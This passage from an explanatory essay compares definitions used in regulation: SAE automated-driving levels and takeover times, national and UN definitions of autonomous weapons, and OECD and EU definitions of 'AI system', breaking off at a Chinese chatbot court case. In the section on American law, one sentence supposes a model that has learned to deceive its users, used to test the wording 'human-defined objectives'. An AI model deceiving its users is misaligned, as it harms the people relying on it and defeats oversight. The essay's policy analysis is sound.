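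This result assumes that drivers are equally likely to respond to the first three requests. Drivers who know the car will bring itself to safety may respond less often. But even then the car would usually stop, perhaps in an inconvenient place, rather than carry on with nobody in control.

Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that Level 3 as SAE defined it was not a sensible goal. Their preferred design fit Level 4 in the 2014 edition but didn't fit Level 3 or Level 4 in the 2016 edition, so SAE had removed a useful category in the revision.

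The 2021 edition of SAE International's levels partly addresses the criticism. It allows a Level 3 feature to make the car safe without the driver's help in some conditions, and it describes cars that stop in their lane if the driver doesn't respond. But SAE treats that emergency stop as outside the classification, so a car without it can still be Level 3. UN Regulation 157 and China's new standard close this gap where they apply by requiring the car to act if the driver doesn't.

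SAE also expects a Level 3 user to notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as broken suspension, even if the system issues no request to take over. A driver absorbed in a film may not notice it. The industry analysts MacRae and Khan (2023) call the standard "vague and abstract" on Level 3 and complain that it doesn't explain what the driver is allowed to do while the system drives.

### How long does a takeover take?

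J3016 requires "sufficient time" for a Level 3 handover but gives no number. Even in a ten-second handover, a car travelling at 120 kilometres per hour covers 333 metres.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. It measured takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The average across one collection of 520 cases was 2.72 seconds, in which a car travelling at about 120 km/h covers about 90 metres. But the averages of the individual studies in that collection ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and in the longest of those times the car would cover about 660 metres. Within studies, a minority of drivers usually take much longer than the average, so a time limit based on the average would be too short for many of them.

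Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over better when the warning leaves them some time to spare, but worse when it comes unnecessarily early, partly because they may take it for a false alarm. They suggest predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. They caution that results from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, where researchers do much of this work.

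Experimenters have set very different time limits for drivers to respond. Drivers in the simulator study *Highly automated driving* had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button. People in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* had been allowed to sleep in a reclined seat, and had 30 seconds before the car came to a standstill. SAE expects a Level 3 user to stay awake, so the simulated car in the second study was closer to Level 4.

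*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two vehicles alerted their drivers an average of only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. Half a second can't be "sufficient time" at Level 3, but at Level 2 J3016 doesn't expect any warning, because the driver should already be watching.

### Levels as a ladder

SAE says its numbers don't rank features or predict the order in which companies will build them. Brad Templeton, a consultant who worked on Google's early self-driving project, argues in Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018) that people still read the levels as a ranking and a sequence, and that this affected product plans. Carmakers already knew how to build driver assistance, and if the levels were a progression, that expertise would lead them to driverless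 cars. He writes that most companies outside the car industry instead went straight to cars that needed no driver and made little use of driver-assistance technology.

Products did not reach the market in the order of the SAE levels. By Templeton's account, a driverless shuttle, which would be Level 4, was on sale before Tesla offered Level 2, and Audi announced a Level 3 feature later still. Templeton proposed in *Of the SAE's robocar "levels" only level 4 will be meaningful* (2016) dropping the levels and classifying self-driving cars by the roads and conditions they can handle. He later suggested treating driver assistance as a separate technology.

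Templeton knows the industry well, but he offers no evidence that a carmaker changed its plans because of the levels. Carmakers had invested in driver assistance and had customers willing to pay for it, so they would probably have improved it step by step under any classification.

The SAE levels also give a narrow idea of progress. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987, largely because its designers kept other traffic off the line. A city might get useful driverless transport sooner by giving simple vehicles their own lane than by waiting for cars with better sensors, but a vehicle's SAE level doesn't help anyone compare those options.

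There is better evidence that the levels confuse the public. Surveys in the MIT AgeLab's *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* found that consumers could distinguish only the extremes of the scale. The researchers also tried more everyday terms, with mixed results, and proposed a simpler distinction between "driving" and "riding". Even the research firm J.D. Power, which quizzed the public on automation, made a mistake. Streetsblog USA's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) found that one of the quiz's "right" answers contradicted J3016, which warns against calling a Level 4 feature "fully automated".

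It is much less clear whether this confusion has killed anyone. Templeton believes that the levels played "a small, but real role" in Tesla drivers' deaths by making Autopilot seem almost self-driving, though he accepts that they were not the only cause. He doesn't identify a driver who relied on an SAE level, and the name "Autopilot" is more likely to have misled drivers.

### Koopman's alternatives

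Inagaki thought SAE should have called its categories modes, not levels. Koopman has designed a set of modes for the public and lawmakers, leaving the SAE levels to engineers. autoevolution's *AV Safety Expert Proposes a New Classification for Autonomy Levels* lists four modes. The responsibilities below follow Koopman's first version, from 2021, which split autonomous operation in two by whether a person still had to handle matters such as children's seat belts.

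| Mode | Who does what | Who is responsible for driving mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | A person drives with some help | The driver |
| Supervised automation | The car drives and a person watches | The person, unless the car does something an ordinary driver couldn't correct |
| Autonomous operation | The car drives and nobody needs to watch | No human driver |
| Vehicle testing | A trained tester supervises unfinished technology | The organisation running the test |

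Under this scheme, Uber's cars in San Francisco would clearly have been in the testing mode. Koopman would probably put Tesla's city-driving feature there too, because he thinks ordinary owners can't safely supervise a car that turns at junctions.

Koopman's *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) proposes a smaller change to the law. A Level 2 feature that could also turn at an intersection or use an entrance or exit ramp would become "Level 2+" and be regulated like Level 3. SAE prohibits such labels because a driver can't be partly responsible for watching the road. Koopman's version avoids that problem because the driver's duty stays the same and only the car's abilities differ. An inspector could also identify a Level 2+ feature by watching the car turn, without knowing what the manufacturer intended.

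The new category would not have covered the crashes the NTSB investigated, because in each one Autopilot was only following a road. For ordinary Level 2 features, Koopman wants cars to enforce their own operating limits and monitor their drivers with cameras. A regulator could require both, whichever categories it used.

### How much of this is SAE's fault?

Defenders of J3016 can fairly say that critics often blame it for other people's errors. Koopman himself complains in *SAE J3016 User Guide* that much of what people write about it is misleading or wrong. Companies would also have had reasons to blur responsibility if J3016 had never existed. Tesla chose the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and SAE advises against the term "self-driving". The judge in the California case said that Tesla's naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according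 to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

The exemption behind the Level 2 loophole is also older than J3016. When Nevada passed the first American law on self-driving cars in 2011, carmakers insisted that it not apply to their products. Templeton recalls that the state exempted driver assistance up to and including systems like the later Autopilot. Lawmakers elsewhere would probably have made the same exemption even without SAE's levels.

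The loophole is mainly a fault in the laws. SAE had warned that manufacturers assign the levels and that no set of tests can verify them. Lawmakers who exempted everything at Level 2 gave companies a strong reason to claim that level, with little check on whether the claim was true. NHTSA is similarly responsible for the lack of limits on where drivers can use Level 2 features, because it didn't carry out a specific recommendation from 2017.

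SAE is more clearly at fault over Level 3. The 2014 edition already had a category for a car that requests help and then makes itself safe, so the committee could have kept it. This was an avoidable error even by the strict test, though regulators have limited the damage by adding the missing duty themselves. SAE also chose numbers that look like a ranking, but the AgeLab's mixed results with other terms suggest that better names would have removed only some of the confusion.

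Drivers become inattentive because the car drives well for months before they suddenly have to take over, not because of the wording or the laws. Anyone who sells such a car will face that problem, whatever they call the feature. Without J3016, American regulators would probably have kept NHTSA's 2013 scale, which also had ascending numbered levels and a Level 3 at which drivers could look away but had to be ready to take over.

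## What happened where no definition was agreed, as with autonomous weapons?

No definition of an autonomous weapon binds more than one country. Governments have discussed these weapons at the UN since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the parties replaced informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017. The parties adopt the group's reports by consensus, so a single country can block them. Meanwhile, several governments and the Red Cross wrote their own definitions.

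### Four definitions and one weapon

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, the same year the Defense Science Board advised the department to stop using levels of automation. The directive uses a single test. Its 2023 revision calls a weapon autonomous if it "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The 2012 version said "human operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the new directive defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

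The UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) used a much narrower definition. China proposed five criteria in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, and a weapon had to meet all of them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) based its definition on what it calls a weapon's critical functions. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) records an expert meeting on those functions.

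| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Does it cover a munition that hunts for radars? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | It selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator | Yes |
| Britain, 2011 | It understands "higher level intent and direction" | No |
| China, 2018 | It is lethal, has no human control during the whole task, can't be stopped, attacks regardless of target or conditions, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations | No |
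| Red Cross | It selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Yes |

The munition in the last column is a small aircraft with a warhead. An air force might launch one over a district where it expects air-defence radars but doesn't know their positions. The munition circles for hours. When a radar switches on, the munition compares the signal with a stored library, finds a match and dives into the antenna. Israel's Harpy has worked roughly this way since the 1990s.

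Under the American definition this weapon is autonomous, because the munition selects which radar to hit. A missile fired at a radar that an operator had already chosen would be only semi-autonomous, even if it steered itself there. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different three to approve it again before the armed forces field it. Some autonomous weapons are exempt, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision, or a drone that jams enemy radars without destroying them.

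The British definition excludes the munition, because matching a signal to a library falls far short of understanding a commander's intent. Under the 2011 note, it wouldn't even count as an unmanned aircraft, because it was designed mainly to deliver a warhead and not to return. British lawyers would still have to review it, as they do every new weapon.

China's criteria exclude the Harpy for at least two reasons: it attacks only radars, and it doesn't learn. China had already bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s. The Red Cross definition, the broadest of the four, covers the Harpy, the ship's gun and arguably some mines. The American directive excludes mines altogether.

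### Why the definitions differed so much

Part of the disagreement comes from the two senses of "autonomy". In the American and Red Cross definitions, it means operating without human intervention. Britain's definition is closer to the other sense, because it describes a machine that understands intent and can therefore work out its own course of action.

The definitions also differ because their drafters expected different rules to follow from them. The American directive's definition can be broad because a weapon that meets it faces extra review but no ban. China told the UN talks in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but no weapon that existed at the time met its criteria. British governments promised never to develop fully autonomous weapons, and their definition also made that promise easy to keep.

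Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* told a parliamentary committee that the reference to higher-level intent set a "very high (and possibly unattainable) technical bar" and diverged from many other countries' definitions. *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, by the campaign group Article 36, reported that the Ministry of Defence had itself acknowledged the difference. By 2018 the ministry was showing more flexibility, which Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) attributed to pressure from campaigners and members of parliament. The ministry has since withdrawn the doctrine.

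The British definition may also now cover more systems, even though nobody has rewritten it. Language models now follow loosely worded instructions and plan how to carry them out. A weapons inspector has no way to determine whether that amounts to "understanding", whereas under the American test the inspector only has to determine who picks the target.

### The text of September 2026

The expert group finally agreed on wording on 4 September 2026. The group calls it a characterisation, and it is not binding. Under this wording, weapons and other technology "operating together" count as a lethal autonomous weapon system if they can identify, select and engage a target, and kill, without an operator stepping in. A single weapon is enough.

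The radar-hunting munition fits this description if its strike could kill the radar's crew. It is unclear whether it fits when the target is an unstaffed antenna. The text requires neither understanding nor learning, so it is much closer to the American and Red Cross definitions than to the British or Chinese ones. China is a party to the treaty and did not block the text.

Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the wording leaves unclear what counts as part of a weapon. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that a weapon could work without. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without it. The group's Dutch chair said the new phrase, "operating together", means the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a military network,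 a drone may spot a vehicle, a distant server may identify it and the nearest launcher may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so nobody can list the weapon's parts in advance. Countries that must review new weapons under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions might then have to review sensors and software that aren't weapons themselves.

Another change may narrow the scope. The provisional wording of November 2024, which the Congressional Research Service reproduces, covered systems that "identify and/or select" targets and engage them. The 2026 text joins all three verbs with "and", so, read literally, it excludes a machine that can select targets only after a person has identified them.

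Neither version covers software that recommends targets to a person. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armed conflict, made this point about the earlier draft, citing the AI systems that Israel has reportedly used to inform targeting in Gaza. An officer's approval counts as human intervention even if it comes only a few seconds after each recommendation.

### No treaty talks yet

The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, said that 128 countries supported the agreed text. The head of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the text didn't fully reflect the group's progress but was good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

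Support for negotiating on the basis of the group's draft had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 46 countries ready to do so at the end of 2025. Another 26 joined them at the March 2026 session and four more at the final session, bringing the total to 76. Seventy of these were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

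The treaty's parties decide by consensus, so a majority isn't enough. Their review conference met in Geneva in November, and on the 18th the Red Cross urged governments to act (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Two days later the conference extended the expert group's drafting work to 2028. The parties could not agree to begin negotiating a new protocol, and they left it to the group to recommend whether its text should be legally binding (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General had called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026 (UNODA, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

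### Was the missing definition to blame?

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the lack of a definition had "hampered" the talks. This is plausible, because governments can hardly restrict a weapon if each has a different one in mind. The growth in support during 2026 also suggests a common draft helped, though many of the 76 countries had probably wanted a treaty anyway. Automated Decision Research counts 130 countries that support a treaty in general terms.

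The events of autumn 2026 count against Work's explanation. If the missing definition had been the main obstacle, agreeing on one should have opened the way to negotiations, but it didn't. Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations. The United States and Russia argue that existing law is sufficient, an objection that no definition would answer. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell describes the underlying dispute as one between people who think security depends on having the latest weapons and people who think it depends first on respect for law.

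This is an imperfect test, because the text was only eleven weeks old when the conference ended and is vague enough for a reluctant government to keep arguing about its meaning. But *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* had already blamed a small group of highly militarised states for blocking progress, and that account explains the November result better than a misunderstanding over vocabulary does.

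An early definition would probably have been worse than none. In 2014 Britain was still using its 2011 definition, and by 2018 China had proposed its five criteria. Any government could reject a text that covered its own weapons, so the most likely agreement was one that covered almost no government's weapons. Such a treaty would have banned weapons that did not exist, and governments could have cited it as evidence that the Harpy and its successors were acceptable. Changing the definition later would have required consensus again.

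The best counterargument is that a usable definition already existed. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* calls the Pentagon's 2012 definition the most common one, and researchers and campaigners used it throughout the debate without waiting for the UN. Governments might have adopted it in 2014. However, the United States wrote it for an internal review procedure and would have viewed the same wording very differently in a treaty that imposed a ban.

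The expert group's instructions to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature" made this problem worse, because delegates had to describe the weapon before they knew whether a ban, a set of limits or a voluntary code would apply to it. A cautious delegate will then hold out for narrow wording. The countries that banned cluster munitions in 2008 worked in a better order. They first committed to prohibiting cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians, then settled exactly which ones those were in the final negotiations. Drafters of any scope definition, including in civilian law, can judge how wide it should be only when they know what duty comes with it.

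### Regulating control instead of the weapon

Some participants have tried to avoid the need for a definition by regulating what people do. In 2013, Article 36 began to argue that every attack should be under "meaningful human control", whatever the weapon. The CCW parties moved some way towards this in 2019, when they agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of force. In 2025 the expert group's chair circulated a paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

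The American directive already works partly like this. Its definition determines which weapons need senior approval, but its central duty, to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so a contractor can't escape it by arguing that a weapon is only semi-autonomous. The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within a time and area consistent with its operators' intentions, or else stop or request further input. A commander might allow the radar-hunting munition two hours over a district with no civilian airport, because the munition could mistake an airport's radar for a target.

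A rule about human control could also cover software that recommends targets. An investigator could then ask whether an officer approved a strike, how long the officer had to decide, what information was on the screen and how often anyone rejected a recommendation. These questions are sensible because people are bad at supervising automation that is nearly always right.

This approach still needs a boundary, but a mistake in drawing it matters less. For example, a control rule covering all uses of force would include a soldier with a rifle, but the soldier would already comply by aiming. The word "meaningful" is a harder problem. It is a broad standard of the kind Hart recommended, but no specialist agency exists to turn it into rules for autonomous weapons. Each military would decide for itself how much control was enough, so two militaries could reach opposite conclusions about the same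 munition.

### What is different about arms talks

The UN's rules for automated driving, adopted in the same year, show how much the forum matters. A single objection can stop a CCW protocol, whereas a few objections can't stop Regulation 185. Carmakers also want a common definition because it lets them sell one design in many countries, and they have to show an assessor evidence about their software to get approval. Armies have no such commercial incentive to agree on a definition, and they have good reason to keep their software secret. Inspectors who examined a captured or exported munition might not be able to tell whether it normally waits for a person's approval, and its owner could change that with an update.

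Governments that want a treaty can negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for cluster munitions after CCW talks stalled. They could then choose a broad definition. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions convention, and a treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably not bind them either.

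## How was "AI system" defined, and what does the wording decide?

Governments have had far less trouble agreeing on a definition of "AI system" than on one of autonomous weapons, because the
 text they agreed on banned nothing. The OECD's member countries started work on it in 2018 and adopted it in May 2019 as part of a non-binding recommendation. Legislatures have since copied the wording into binding law, and in the European Union it now determines whether most of the AI Act's rules can apply to a piece of software.

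### From a textbook to a law

The definition comes from the concept of an "agent" in Russell and Norvig's textbook. An agent perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. A self-driving car, for example, senses with cameras and radar and acts with its steering, engine and brakes. Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function, an abstract rule that assigns an action to whatever the agent has perceived, from the agent program, the software that carries out this rule on a physical machine.

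Sun and colleagues traced how an OECD expert group adapted this picture in 2019. The group described an AI system as sensors, actuators and an "operational logic" between them, nearly the same as the agent function. It also allowed people to serve as the sensors or actuators. Otherwise a program that calculates credit scores would not have counted as an AI system, because a bank employee turns the score into a loan or a refusal.

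ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a vocabulary of AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022. It defines an AI system as an "engineered system" and, like the OECD's 2019 definition, refers to human-defined objectives. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted both definitions for its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 but left out "human-defined".

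The OECD and the EU influenced each other's definitions. The European Commission drew on the OECD's 2019 definition for its draft AI Act in 2021. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, and said one aim was to align with rules being developed in the EU and Japan. The EU then used most of the revised text in Article 3(1) of the final Act.

### What the OECD changed in 2023

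| Part of the definition | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | Same |
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What it does | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" |
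| Surroundings | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Independence | "varying levels of autonomy" | Autonomy, plus "adaptiveness after deployment" |

Several of these changes are minor. The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" because contrasting "real" with "virtual" implied that virtual environments aren't real. It added "content" to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate text, images or video. It mentioned adaptiveness because some systems, such as speech recognition that adjusts to its user's voice, keep changing after release.

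The change to objectives mattered more. The OECD gave the example of ChatGPT, whose developers did not explicitly program its objectives. It acquired them partly by imitating human writing and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of its answers guide further training.

The OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum the following March. According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, a summary of its main points, objectives fall into four overlapping categories:

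- **Explicit and human-defined.** A developer writes the objective into the software, for example as a score that a game-playing program tries to maximise.
- **Implicit in rules.** A driving system may have a rule to stop at red lights. The rule serves the aim of avoiding accidents, but that aim appears nowhere in the software.
- **Implicit in training data.** A language model learns to imitate human writing, and its engineers may not know what objectives the data contain.
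- **Not fully known in advance.** A recommendation system gradually learns what each user wants.

The OECD still maintains that a system's objectives can always be traced back to a person who started its development. Under that view, "human-defined" was more ambiguous than wrong. A person decides to train a model to predict the next word, but nobody writes down all the objectives the model acquires in training. The difference between the objective a person chose and the ones the model acquires matters for alignment.

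Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks the revision made the definition worse. In an essay in *Lineage Entries*, a 2026 collection by Custis, Walker and colleagues, she complains that it is unclear what an implicit objective is, and that the new text hides the developers and gives AI a misleading mystique. Her complaint about clarity is fair, since the four categories appear only in the memorandum. But Christine Custis, who wrote about the 2019 version for the same collection, points out that the objectives of AI agents may not always be human-defined. If the OECD had kept "human-defined" in the definition, a company could have argued that such an agent was not an AI system.

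### The older phrase in American law

Congress copied the 2019 wording into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The words "human-defined objectives" were still in the official edition of the U.S. Code chapter *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) and in an unofficial online copy of *15 U.S.C. § 9401* in March 2026. Nathan Walker, who teaches AI law at Rutgers University, counts six executive orders from 2023 to 2025 that use this definition.

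In the 2026 collection, Walker proposes that Congress change the phrase to "direct or indirect human-defined objectives" and add references to generating content and adapting after deployment. He also found that federal documents still cite an older definition from a 2018 defence act, which described AI in terms of thinking or acting like a human. The White House budget office cited it in 2025, four years after the newer definition became law.

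States have mostly used the newer phrase in their AI laws. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 refers to "any explicit or implicit objective", and Texas used almost identical wording in 2025. California used "explicit or implicit objectives" in a general definition it adopted for several of its codes in 2024. Maryland kept the older phrase, "human-defined objectives", in a 2024 law on AI in state agencies.

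The older wording has probably done little harm in the 2020 Act, which coordinates federal research and puts no safety duties on developers. It would be riskier in a law that imposed such duties. A developer whose model had learned to deceive its users could argue that deception was never a human-defined objective. A court would probably answer that the developer had set other objectives for the same system, but the newer phrase would avoid the argument.

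### How the EU replaced a list with a test

The Commission's 2021 draft listed the techniques that counted as AI, including machine learning but also general statistical procedures and optimisation methods. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) reports that critics said the list would cover a lot of conventional software and might miss future techniques, and that they doubted officials could update it fast enough.

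The Council, which represents the member states, dropped the list in a compromise draft. It moved the techniques into recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, and named logistic regression as a form of machine learning. The final Act names no specific statistical method. To count as an AI system, a system must "infer" how to generate its outputs, and Recital 12 excludes systems that run only on rules written by people.

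The definition took effect on 2 February 2025. Four days later the European Commission approved draft guidelines on it, which it formally adopted in July. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements.

| Element | How the Commission interprets it |
|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum or even biological computers |
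| Autonomy | Some independence from people; a system can qualify even if a person types in every input |
| Adaptiveness | Optional |
| Objectives | Explicit or implicit, and possibly different from the provider's intended purpose |
| Inference | Indispensable; techniques include machine learning and reasoning from encoded knowledge |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
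| Influence | Can affect physical objects or digital spaces |

Most of these elements exclude few systems. A payroll program runs on a machine, works without supervision, has an objective and makes decisions that move money. Inference is the only element that clearly separates this program from an AI system.

The Commission then lists four groups of software that fall outside the definition:

- Systems that improve mathematical optimisation, such as machine learning that speeds up an established physics simulation.
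- Basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database or displaying sales figures.
- Classical heuristics, which are problem-solving shortcuts that people have programmed.
- Simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* reports that the Commission intends to update them as new cases arise.

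### Four machines

| Machine | OECD, 2023 | EU, with the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | Arguably | No |
| Chess program that searches ahead | Yes | Contradictory |
| Linear regression that predicts house prices | Probably | Unclear |
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes |

A thermostat that turns on the heating below 19 degrees seems to fit the OECD's 2019 definition, because it is a machine that makes decisions about a real environment to pursue an objective that a person set. The OECD's 2023 text doesn't clearly exclude it either, because its examples include a driving system with a hand-written rule about red lights. The EU excludes the thermostat because a person wrote its only rule. A thermostat that learned its owners' habits from months of data would probably be an AI system in the EU, but one that just averaged last week's arrival times might count as simple prediction.

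A traditional chess program considers the possible moves, assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply, and chooses the move with the least bad result. Programmers write the formula that scores each position, for example by making a rook worth five pawns. The Commission cites this method, called minimax, as a classical heuristic that doesn't count as AI. But minimax is a search method, and the Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques that don't need to learn from data.

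The OECD describes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as an AI system. Its engineers supplied the rules of chess, but its good moves came largely from its reasoning about how the game might continue. Mitchell also regards Deep Blue as AI, but she doesn't think it "infers" anything, so she considers the OECD's wording too narrow. The Commission, the OECD and Mitchell interpret almost the same words differently.

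A **linear regression** finds the straight line that best fits past data. If someone chooses to predict house prices from floor area, the computer calculates a starting price and an amount to add per square metre. The Commission excludes systems that accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression", because it says these systems can infer but don't go beyond basic data processing. This conflicts with Recital 12, which states that the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing.

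The Commission adds that many years of established use can indicate that a system does only basic data processing. This test is strange because Article 3(1) doesn't mention a method's age, and a familiar method can still produce unfair outcomes for people.

A chatbot built on a large language model is an AI system under both texts. Even the American definition of 2020 probably covers it, though Walker worries that someone could misread that definition because it doesn't mention generating content.

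### Two nearly identical credit scores

The uncertainty over regression matters most in lending. The AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but many lenders calculate scores with logistic regression, a method related to linear regression that estimates the probability of an event such as a missed payment. Industry representatives have repeatedly told the Commission that they doubt logistic regression counts as AI.

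Poretschkin proposes a scale for such cases, based on how much of a system's structure comes from data.

| Level | What the data determine | Is it AI under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; people fix every rule | No |
| 1 | Numbers in a fixed formula, as in ordinary regression | Unclear |
| 2 | Which of several predefined options to use | Unclear |
| 3 | The structure itself, as in a decision tree | Yes |
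| 4 | Even the features the system uses, as in a neural network | Yes |

The same paper describes two scorecards built from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard gives applicants points for characteristics such as their income and past late payments. For the first scorecard, an algorithm chose where to divide incomes into bands and which characteristics to include. For the second, a person made those choices using statistical tables. Logistic regression then set the points for both.

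The scorecards performed almost equally well. Given a random borrower who repaid and another who defaulted, the automated scorecard ranked them correctly 85.2% of the time and the manual one 85.0%. They also scored late payments in nearly the same way. Both gave 8 points to people with no payments 30 to 59 days late. The automated scorecard deducted 13 points for one such payment and 28 for two or more, while the manual one deducted 14 and 29. But the automated scorecard is an AI system because it is at level 3, while the manual one is at level 1 and may not be.

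A lender could exploit this difference. If its analysts replaced the algorithm's income bands with their own, the scorecard could drop to level 1, although applicants would receive much the same scores. A defender of the distinction could argue that analysts have to look at each band they draw, whereas nobody may have examined the bands an algorithm found. That is a good reason to be stricter with a neural network, whose structure is hard to read, but a weak one here because both scorecards are short tables of points. If the law is meant to protect people from unfair refusals, excluding the manual scorecard is under-inclusion in Hart's sense.

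The definition's unclear boundary is a problem only when a borderline technique is used for a regulated purpose. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, so counting a regression that predicts house prices as AI would add almost no burden. The EU could have avoided much of the dispute by regulating automated credit scoring regardless of the method used.

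### Too broad and too narrow

Mitchell also considers the OECD definition too broad. A traditional weather forecast takes in measurements, applies equations from physics and produces predictions that affect what farmers plant. Most people wouldn't call it AI, but she thinks it fits the wording. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by excluding physics-based forecasting, even when machine learning speeds up some of the calculations.

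Other critics want the Act to cover more software. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) explains that a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a computer, falls outside the Act however complicated it is, and notes that some legal scholars would prefer a broader scope. Their position makes sense if the aim is to protect people from automated decisions, because a program with badly written rules can wrongly deny someone a benefit just as a neural network can.

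Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, go further and argue that policy intended to govern "AI" will necessarily fail, however the term is defined, because it doesn't refer to a unified class of technologies. They are right that findings about one kind of AI often don't apply to another. But a legal category can be useful even if the things in it don't form a natural class. "Vehicle" covers bicycles and lorries, and traffic law gives them different duties. The AI Act similarly sets separate requirements for credit scoring and chatbots. Luccioni and LaCroix's argument is stronger against laws that impose the same duty on everything called AI.

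### How "model" and "system" became blurred

Modern AI products usually combine a trained model with other software. A company may write the instructions the model receives before each conversation, connect it to a database and filter its answers. The distinction between model and system matters because one company often trains the model and another builds the product.

Sun and colleagues reviewed official documents and screened 896 academic papers, keeping 37. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and terms related to it. They also found that the OECD had changed what it meant by "model".

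In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the system's surroundings. For a delivery robot, this might be a map of the streets. The operational logic, which decides where the robot goes, was separate. In 2022 the OECD replaced "operational logic" with "AI model" in its diagram, but its text still described a model as a representation. Its 2024 memorandum described a model in at least five ways, including as a component, a representation and a rule for choosing actions. The robot's "model" could now be either the map or whatever decides the route.

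The OECD had reason to broaden the term, since large language models perform tasks directly and many modern systems don't contain a separate representation of the world. But it kept the old meaning alongside the new one.

The EU then assigned different duties to providers of general-purpose AI models and providers of high-risk AI systems. *It's complicated* (2025) points out that Article 3 defines an AI system but not an AI model. Recital 97 does explain that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Commission left the difference between systems and general-purpose models out of its guidelines on AI systems.

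### Who should have fixed AlienChat?

AlienChat was a Chinese companion app that ran on another company's language model. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted its two developers of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the ability to write sexual content came from the model and that their app only gave users access to it.

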